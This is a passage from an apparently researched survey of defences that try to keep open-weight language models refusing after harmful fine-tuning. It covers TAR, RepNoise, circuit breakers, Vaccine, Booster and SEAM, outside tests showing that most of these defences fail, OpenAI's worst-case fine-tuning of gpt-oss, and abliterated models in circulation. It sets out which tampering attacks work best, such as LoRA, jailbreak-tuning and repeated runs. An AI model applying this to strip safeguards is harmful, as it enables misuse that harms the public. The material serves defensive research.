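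Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, also require that the protection extend to harmful data the developer has never seen, and that the model still learn harmless tasks about as well as before.

Nobody can compute the worst case over all attacks, so the methods below approximate it with something easier to compute, such as a few simulated attacks or a small disturbance inside the network. Much of their weakness comes from the difference between that approximation and the true worst case.

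### A model with two weights

Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer is the product $ab$ of two weights. The first, $a$, is how well the model represents the harmful subject internally. The second, $b$, is how strongly it uses that representation in its answers. The attacker wants $ab = 1$ and trains on the loss

$$L(a,b) = (1-ab)^2$$

The developer can make $ab$ zero by setting only $b$ to zero or by setting both weights to zero. Either way, the attacker's loss is 1. But harmless tasks also use $a$, so suppose lowering it reduces utility by $0.2(1-a)^2$. The developer scores each setting by the attacker's loss minus this reduction, and higher is better. The table compares the two settings before and after the attacker takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.25.

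| Setting | Loss before the step | Loss after the step | Utility cost | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=0$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $a=0,\ b=0$ | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first setting switches off the output but keeps the representation, which resembles a refusal that is only a few tokens deep. A developer who looks only at the untouched model prefers this setting, while one who simulates one attack step prefers the second.

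The simulation also changes which weights the training adjusts. At $a=1, b=0$, the gradient of the attacker's loss is $(0, -2)$, so a developer who raises that loss without simulating the attack lowers only $b$. After one simulated step, the attacker is at $a=1, b=0.5$, where the gradient is $(-0.5, -1)$, so a developer who uses this gradient lowers both weights.

The second setting is less secure than it appears in the table, because it stops the attacker only if both weights are exactly zero. Starting from $a=0.01, b=0$, the attacker's loss stays above 0.96 for eight steps, then drops below 0.25 at the thirteenth. A developer who simulated only eight steps would have seen the attacker make almost no progress.

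### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, applies this idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four operations:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along that run, measure on separate examples how much of the safeguard the copy has lost, and compute the gradient of this loss.
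3. Compute a second gradient, for utility, on harmless text and the uncopied weights.
4. Throw away the copy and update the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients. This is the outer update.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

It averages over a sample of attacks, whereas the ideal problem asks for the worst one. The utility term adds the usual loss on harmless text to a penalty for changing the model's hidden states $h$ on that text:

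$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

For refusals, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the DPO loss from ordinary preference training. With a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$ to the same request $x$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_{a(\theta)}(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_{a(\theta)}(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

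where $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the original model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss is low if the attacked copy still leans towards refusing.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge, and the choice of loss mattered a great deal. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a method that maximises the attacker's loss after simulated fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of simulated fine-tuning and then fell again. They had more success maximising entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. By the end of training, the simulated attacker made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

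### Why the gradients are approximate

The outer update needs to know how a change in the released weights would affect the model after an attack. For one attack step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = (I - \eta \mathbf{H})\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

$I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss. For eight billion weights, $\mathbf{H}$ has 64 quintillion entries. Software can multiply by $\mathbf{H}$ without writing it out, but it would have to do so for each of the 64 steps and keep the data for the whole run.

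TAR leaves out $\mathbf{H}$ and applies the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original ones. In the two-weight model, the exact gradient for the setting $a=1, b=0$ is $(-1, -0.75)$ and the approximate one is $(-0.5, -1)$. The approximation has the right signs, but it puts too much of the change into the output weight and too little into the representation.

Even so, TAR takes a lot of computation. The refusal version needs 100 outer updates, which involve about 6,400 simulated attack steps, and the knowledge version needs 750 updates and about 48,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues ran it on eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They saved some computation by treating the intermediate points of a single 64-step run as attacks of different lengths.

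### What TAR achieved in its authors' tests

The results were much better for knowledge than for refusals. In the first three rows, harm is accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and utility is accuracy on MMLU without the related subjects. In the last row, harm is the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) on HarmBench, and utility is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test. All harm figures for TAR are averages after fine-tuning attacks.

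| Safeguard | Harm without TAR | Harm with TAR | Utility without TAR | Utility with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical knowledge | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Refusals | 72.5% | 63.9% | 8.1 | 6.3 |

For refusals, TAR made only a small improvement, lowering the attack success rate by less than nine points compared with ordinary refusal training, while the model's conversation score fell by a large 1.8 points out of 10. The knowledge safeguards are stronger, but they reduce utility by 10.6 points on average, which is also well beyond the 10% tolerance that Hossain and colleagues use.

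Some failures don't show up in the averages. Of the 26 attacks on the biosecurity model, 18 left its accuracy at 30% or lower, but four restored it to 60% or more. One of the two LoRA attacks raised it to 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. This safeguard failed within 500 steps against the best attack.

TAR protects best against attacks like the ones it simulates. When Tamirisa and colleagues left a two-stage attack out of the simulated set, that attack raised accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% after they included it. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, though developers would have to anticipate each attack first.

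Tamirisa and colleagues claimed less resistance in the later version of their paper. In 2024 they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and they reported attacks of up to 5,000. In the 2025 version, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, and their attacks normally lasted 500. Outside researchers had found that the result at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues then discovered a software bug that had made the test attacks reuse example orders from the simulated attacks. After fixing it, they repeated one attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in every run, and after that the runs diverged.

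The two-weight model also showed a plateau followed by a fall. In the real model, the plateau lasted longer when the inner loop was longer, so a developer can delay the fall further by using more computing power.

Models safeguarded with TAR can still be fine-tuned for ordinary uses. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when the safeguard withstood an attack, the model's general accuracy usually collapsed. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, though they note that it could also affect an innocent user whose data contains some of the blocked material.

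### Scrambling the representation of harmful content

RepNoise (Representation Noising), by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, doesn't simulate an attack. It tries to remove the internal information that an attacker would build on, which in the two-weight model means lowering $a$. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$$

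The first term keeps the loss on harmless text low. The last term makes harmful answers improbable. $D_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the model's hidden states on harmful text are from random noise, and minimising it should leave little information about the text in those states.

The noise term was essential. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, at three strengths of attack, and used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74. A version trained with the full method never scored above 0.13, but one trained without the noise term reached 0.77 under the strongest attacks. Training without the noise term had mostly changed the last layers.

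RepNoise's protection seems to depend on changes to the early layers. With the first ten layers kept fixed during RepNoise training, the harmfulness score after an attack was 0.73, as if there had been no defence. Keeping the last dozen layers fixed made almost no difference.

The defence reduced the model's utility only slightly. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the model learned five harmless text-writing tasks as well as before. But training on one of these tasks weakened the defence. The same harmful fine-tuning then raised the score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 or less after training on any of the other four. Harmless fine-tuning may therefore weaken a tamper-resistant safeguard before anyone attacks it.

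RepNoise assumes an attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning on data much like the developer's own. It held up when Rosati and colleagues attacked it with examples from entire categories of harm, such as violence or crime, that they had withheld from the defence. But all those examples came from one dataset, BeaverTails. Harmful questions from a different dataset could break the defence, and so could more data or larger training steps. The developer also has to collect pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which is expensive.

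The defence RepNoise reduces harmful representations in a model but does not eliminate them, although *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes it as a defence that does. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless inputs by the model's hidden states. RepNoise made these classifiers less accurate, but they could still partly tell the two apart.

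Circuit breakers rest on a similar idea but address a different threat. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop a model that has already begun a harmful answer because a clever prompt got past its refusals. Their training compares the hidden states $h_\theta$ of the new model with those of the original, $h_0$. On harmful answers it minimises

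$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_0(x), h_\theta(x))\big)$$

which is zero once the new state is at a right angle to the old one. On harmless text it minimises the distance $\lVert h_0(x) - h_\theta(x)\rVert$ instead. The rerouting loss dominates at the start of training, and by the end the two have equal weight. The method trains only LoRA matrices, so it needs far less memory than TAR.

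This method worked very well against prompts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests over ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the MT-Bench score barely moved, from 8.05 to 8.00. Some of the tests gave the attacker direct control over the model's inputs or internal activity, but none changed the trained weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained this way before testing it, attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. One possible reason is that turning a representation to a right angle doesn't delete it, so a small further change to the weights may turn it back.

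### Training under perturbation

A cheaper substitute for a simulated attack is a small disturbance during safety training. Vaccine, by Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), who named their paper *Vaccine* too, adds this disturbance to the model's hidden states. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the hidden states for harmful requests, and suspected that this shift causes the loss of refusals. Vaccine trains the model to refuse in spite of the worst shift $\epsilon$ of limited size:

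$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta, \epsilon)$$

Each training step has two passes. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states. If $g_l$ is that gradient at layer $l$ and $g$ joins those of all layers, the approximate worst shift is

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The second pass adds the shift and updates the weights. Random noise was a poor replacement for a gradient-based shift. In one comparison, random noise left 56% of answers harmful and cut accuracy on the user's task to 74%, while a gradient-based shift left 49% harmful, with 94% accuracy.

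Vaccine assumes a weak attacker, who uploads training data to a company but has no control over the training. With 5% harmful examples in a sentiment dataset, it lowered the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B from 52.6% to 42.8%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. With 20% harmful examples, the share fell only from 60.0% to 56.6%. The test models were badly protected to begin with, as the comparison model gave harmful answers 48.6% of the time even after fine-tuning with no harmful examples.

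The second pass doubles the time for each step of safety training. Huang and colleagues measured only about 0.1 gigabytes of extra memory, but *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) calls the memory overhead significant and disturbs only selected layers to reduce it. The disturbance seems too mild to prepare a model for tampering by someone who controls the weights. In Rosati and colleagues' tests with 10,000 harmful examples, models with Vaccine ended up as harmful as undefended ones.

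*Booster* (2024) moves the disturbance from the hidden states to the weights. It limits how much the loss on harmful data, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$, falls after one simulated step towards that data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

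OpenMark's penalty for protecting a watermark has the same form. The bracket is the attacker's progress in one step. In the two-weight model, which uses an ordinary gradient step, that progress is 0.75 when only $b$ is zero and 0 when both weights are zero, so this criterion also favours the deeper change. Booster simulates one attack step where TAR simulates 64, so it needs correspondingly less compute. Each update takes the gradient of the refusal loss and two gradients on harmful data. According to *Booster*, the method reduces the harm from fine-tuning while the model still learns the user's task. Like Vaccine, it addresses harmful examples mixed into a customer's data.

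Latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures, works much like Vaccine. It searches for a disturbance of the hidden states that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite it. In a targeted version, the disturbance pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer. These disturbances are meant to stand in for many prompts that nobody has thought of. Each search step needs its own pass through the model, so simulating a stronger attacker takes more compute. The simulated attacker changes the model's hidden states but not its weights, so resistance to fine-tuning would be a side benefit.

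### Making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model

Some methods aim to make a model useless for an attacker's purpose even after the attacker changes it. The idea goes back to Henderson and colleagues, who proposed "self-destructing" models. They aimed only to make the released model no better a starting point for a blocked task than random weights. They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to train to identify gender. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to keep its performance on gender near that of a model trained from random weights, even though the test attacks lasted up to 1,000 steps. Removing the gender information without simulating fine-tuning had no effect. The method requires the developer to name the blocked task in advance, and Henderson and colleagues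 did not test it on large models.

SEAM goes further and damages the model's other abilities. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, start from the gradient $g_a$ of the loss on harmful data and the gradient $g_b$ of the loss on harmless data. A harmful training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this is positive, and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains for this directly:

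$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The second term teaches refusals. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general abilities fell almost to chance before any attack. When they left out the third term, attacks did not damage the model's general abilities.

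As in TAR, second derivatives are an obstacle, because the cosine already contains gradients and training needs the gradient of the cosine. SEAM keeps them but estimates their effect by shifting the weights slightly in a direction $v$ and computing the gradient again:

$$\mathbf{H}v \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Training takes 500 steps, and the cosine term roughly triples the time. After this training, Llama-2-7B averaged 50.8% on four general benchmarks, compared with 51.6% before, and learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original model.

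In the hardest reported test, Wang and colleagues trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The table shows the average rating from a harmfulness classifier, in percent, and the average score on the general benchmarks.

| Attack strength | Undefended: harmful | Undefended: general | SEAM: harmful | SEAM: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
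| 1 (weakest) | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Among models that kept 90% of their general ability, the best of these attacks reached a harmfulness score of 11.7 against SEAM and 79.6 against the undefended model. The strong attacks are excluded because they ruined the model, and the gentlest attack did best. Wang and colleagues call a model compromised when its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its general score exceeds 30%, so this attack narrowly succeeded by their definition.

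SEAM assumes an attacker with full access to the weights, which is realistic for open-weight models. It also assumes that harmful training has to follow something close to the gradient $g_a$. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against several attacks adapted to it. They didn't test attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, which they leave to future work, and they haven't tested very large models.

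Related methods have the same goal. According to Wang and colleagues, SDD makes a model less likely to give high-quality answers as harmful fine-tuning proceeds. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed token.

### Safety from the start of training

All the methods so far modify a finished model. If Ji and colleagues are right about elasticity, a few hundred steps of defensive training will always influence the model less than pretraining does. The alternative is to build safety into pretraining itself. For SafeLM, a small language model, the developers filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer form, and mixed examples of refusal into the pretraining data.

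This objective minimises the usual loss on different text, without a simulated attacker, so any resistance to tampering has to come from the amount of safe material and the lack of earlier unsafe behaviour for fine-tuning to restore. The GPT-2 watermark experiments give that idea only limited support, since learning the watermark from the start did not consistently make it last longer.

This approach requires no extra passes or second derivatives, but the developer has to classify and rewrite text on the scale of a pretraining dataset, and can't add the protection to a model that already exists. An attacker needs much less data to teach the model to comply.

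## Do tamper-resistant refusals hold up when others test them?

Most of the tests that support TAR, RepNoise and similar defences come from their designers. Outside researchers have since repeated some of those tests with small changes and run larger ones. They found some protection against brief or accidental tampering, but none of the defences they tested kept a model refusing under a determined attack while preserving its general abilities.

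### Repeating the designers' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two models that the defenses' designers had published: a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, meant to keep refusing, and a TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meant to lack dangerous biological knowledge. They left out the TAR model meant to preserve refusals because its designers had reported only a marginal benefit.

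Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its designers' model, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code kept that order fixed, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. They ran each attack five times with different random orders. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, but at two of the three attack strengths, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one after the same attack.

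TAR's results varied in the same way. In each of three 1,000-step attacks, the best of five runs restored accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the test of biological knowledge, to more than 60%. TAR's designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%.

Suppose an attack works in 30% of runs. A researcher who tries it once will probably report that the defence held. An attacker who tries it five times succeeds at least once with probability

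$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures, as it did for TAR. Its designers originally averaged results from 28 attacks, but 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset and only two used LoRA, the most effective method, so LoRA hardly affected the average.

Other small changes also weakened the defences. Both did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training program with a widely used one. Changing the learning-rate schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR reliable. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which damages the model. If so, TAR offers little protection against an attack that avoids the instability.

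The format of the questions affected scores even without fine-tuning. An early TAR model scored near chance on WMDP-Bio when the testers compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. When they asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people read its answers, it scored above 45%. A second version fixed this, but it overreacted to harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model had refused.

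The most damaging result for RepNoise was that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Those examples contained no harmful answers, so the information must still have been in the model. Earlier researchers had written or selected the examples because they weaken refusals, so 100 random harmless examples might do less damage.

Qi and colleagues want designers to limit their claims, as manufacturers of safes do, but don't conclude that such defences are worthless. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify the kinds of modification and the attacker's budget, and would rest on repeated attacks designed to defeat that defence.

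### Searching for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues tested defences more systematically with TamperBench. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Two kinds fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one manipulated its internal activity while it ran.

Hossain and colleagues used a search program to try 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering, for 7,560 trials in all. From each set of 40, they picked the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the MMLU-Pro score fell by at most 10% of its starting value. This approximates an attacker who can try repeatedly and wants a model that is still useful.

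Every model had a worst case above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights had worst cases between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging tampering was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that include a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84 over the 21 models, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 for LoRA, so attackers gained little from using a specialised method.

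Larger models were no safer in a smaller follow-up with 30 trials per search. LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

Very small models scored lower, but mainly because their answers were worse. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 over the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

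### What the defences achieved

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model's MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model and a little over 0.10 for guessing. Part of that loss was due to formatting, because 22% of its replies didn't contain the required answer letter. When a judge model also accepted answers in words, the score rose only to 0.24.

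The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so a tampered TAR model counted as useful if it still scored about 0.16. An attacker could get a far more capable model by starting from the undefended Llama. But after the malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended one.

TAR looks much better on average than in the worst case, which matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Hossain and colleagues also scored the answers with a second judge, a small model trained to imitate the first judge's ratings. By that measure, the average harm score over the malicious attacks was 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model, a reduction of nearly half.

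CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, by contrast left the model's general abilities intact, but its average under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as without a defence. Hossain and colleagues called this method, under the name Triplet, a leading defence in the summary of an earlier version of their paper. The final version drops that judgement and concludes that current defences largely fail.

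They also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL and two others stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Two more defences, CTRL and Targeted Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is worse than guessing, and the models were still harmful after tampering. CTRL's basic idea may not be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, and default settings can make a defence look worse than it is.

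### Accidents and determined attackers

Hossain and colleagues also tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, because defences such as Booster were designed for weaker attackers.

They first searched for the version of this attack that did the most harm to each undefended model, and tuned the settings of Booster and TAR against it. They then searched for the best weak and strong attacks on each tuned model. The strong attack was LoRA fine-tuning without the two limits. The table shows the three clearest improvements, as StrongREJECT scores.

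| Model and defence | Weak attack, before | Weak attack, tuned defence | Strong attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or more |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or more |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or more |

On Qwen3-8B, Booster stopped nearly all the harm from the weak attack, but no tuned defence on any of the three models kept harm below 0.82 under the strong one. In most cases, tuning also made the defences reduce the models' capabilities less. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with default settings and by 8 after tuning.

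A company might accidentally run something like the weak attack by training briefly on a dataset with a few harmful examples. It wouldn't try 40 settings and keep the most harmful result, so its model would typically end up safer than the table suggests. A defence like tuned Booster could prevent many such accidents. But someone who wants to remove the refusals can use more harmful data and train for longer.

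The results for entirely harmless data need the same correction. After fine-tuning on this data, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 and the CRL version averaged 0.26. Both figures come from the most harmful of the 40 trials, so they show an unlucky user's result rather than a typical one.

### Reducing a whole run to one number

Testers usually measure a model before and after an attack, and can miss what happens in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning and combined the results into one score:

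$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. $S(t)$ is safety after $t$ steps, defined as the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong. $C(t)$ is capability, defined as the model's average accuracy on three general tests. The published scores appear to treat the whole run as having length 1, so they lie between 0 and 1. TRI multiplies safety by capability at each point, so a model adds little to its score by being safe while it is useless.

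Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering, scored highest of the 11 models, at 0.358. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, a version with circuit breakers scored 0.297, and the TAR version scored lowest, at 0.145. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR achieves safety at the expense of the model's ability to function.

The safety part of TAR's score is high mostly because the model is damaged. It averaged 0.917, which means that TAR answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly. A model that guessed at random would get 25% right and have a safety score of 0.75. The capability part of TAR's score was only 0.144. A model that scores so far below chance is probably failing to answer in the required form, which fits the missing letters that Hossain and colleagues found.

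The score also can't distinguish resistance to the attack from ignorance. A model that never learned much biology gets a high safety value even if the attack changes nothing, which may have raised the rank of some small models. The test doesn't measure whether models refuse, so the ranking doesn't show which models' refusals last longest.

Finally, the integral doesn't show when a safeguard fails. Suppose one model has a combined score of 0.45 for the first half of the run and 0.15 for the second, while another stays at 0.30 throughout. Both get a TRI of 0.30, though a survival curve would show the difference. The first model is better if attackers are likely to give up early, and the second is better if they are not.

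Small gaps in the ranking mean little, because with 100 questions per test, a single safety value has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Latent adversarial training beat the undefended comparison model by only 0.005, and the defended model was built on Llama 3, while the undefended one was Llama 3.1.

### Claimed steps and confirmed steps

Casper and colleagues compared designers' claims with outside tests across the field. Designers often report that their models withstand harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues know of no outside test that confirmed resistance beyond several hundred steps. Models built to resist longer tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

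Part of this gap comes from measuring training in examples in one case and steps in the other. One step usually processes many examples. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, so a claim about 10,000 examples and a test of several hundred steps may describe similar amounts of training. TAR's claims are easier to compare because Tamirisa and colleagues counted steps in both, originally claiming thousands and later hundreds.

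Resisting several hundred steps of fine-tuning would still be an improvement, since Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training and unlearning usually fail within dozens. But *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning also fail against attacks that need no retraining.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

A developer can also test what a model could do once attackers have removed its refusals. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

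The simulated attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. The first part of the test used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while general abilities stayed about the same. OpenAI's own extensive safety training therefore gave no lasting protection against an attacker of this kind.

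The second part was to increase the model's dangerous abilities. In biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on specialist material and on using a web browser. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

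In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack, it never succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to weak time management, tool use and other general skills.

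To judge whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned version with existing models. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly all of the company's internal tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss without the harmful training.

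These results contributed to the decision to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. They support only the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the risk from models already available in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can still add up to a high level of risk.

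The approach works only while the fully unlocked model is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" level. They say that continuing to release models safely will then probably require new methods, such as ways to prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. Methods of that kind have done poorly in outside tests so far.

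Few other developers seem to test for this. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that developers of open-weight models thoroughly examine what their models can do without safeguards. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

### Modified models in circulation

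Many users don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves, because others have already shared versions without them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Many were still there in November, although Hugging Face had taken down one that its maker advertised for cyberattacks.

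WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on the site in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model stops refusing, and the station describes it as a recent method that has made safeguards much easier to remove. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, also found a growing number of uncensored models.

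Such counts are only a rough guide to the danger. They rely largely on labels uploaders choose, so they miss unlabelled models and may include several compressed copies of the same model. They also don't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them.

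## Does removing dangerous knowledge last longer than training refusals?

Whether removal lasts longer depends on how the developer does it. Models trained without the dangerous material have withstood more fine-tuning than models trained to refuse. When developers have instead used unlearning to remove knowledge a model already had, fine-tuning has mostly restored it within a few dozen steps, about as quickly as it removes ordinary refusals.

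### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

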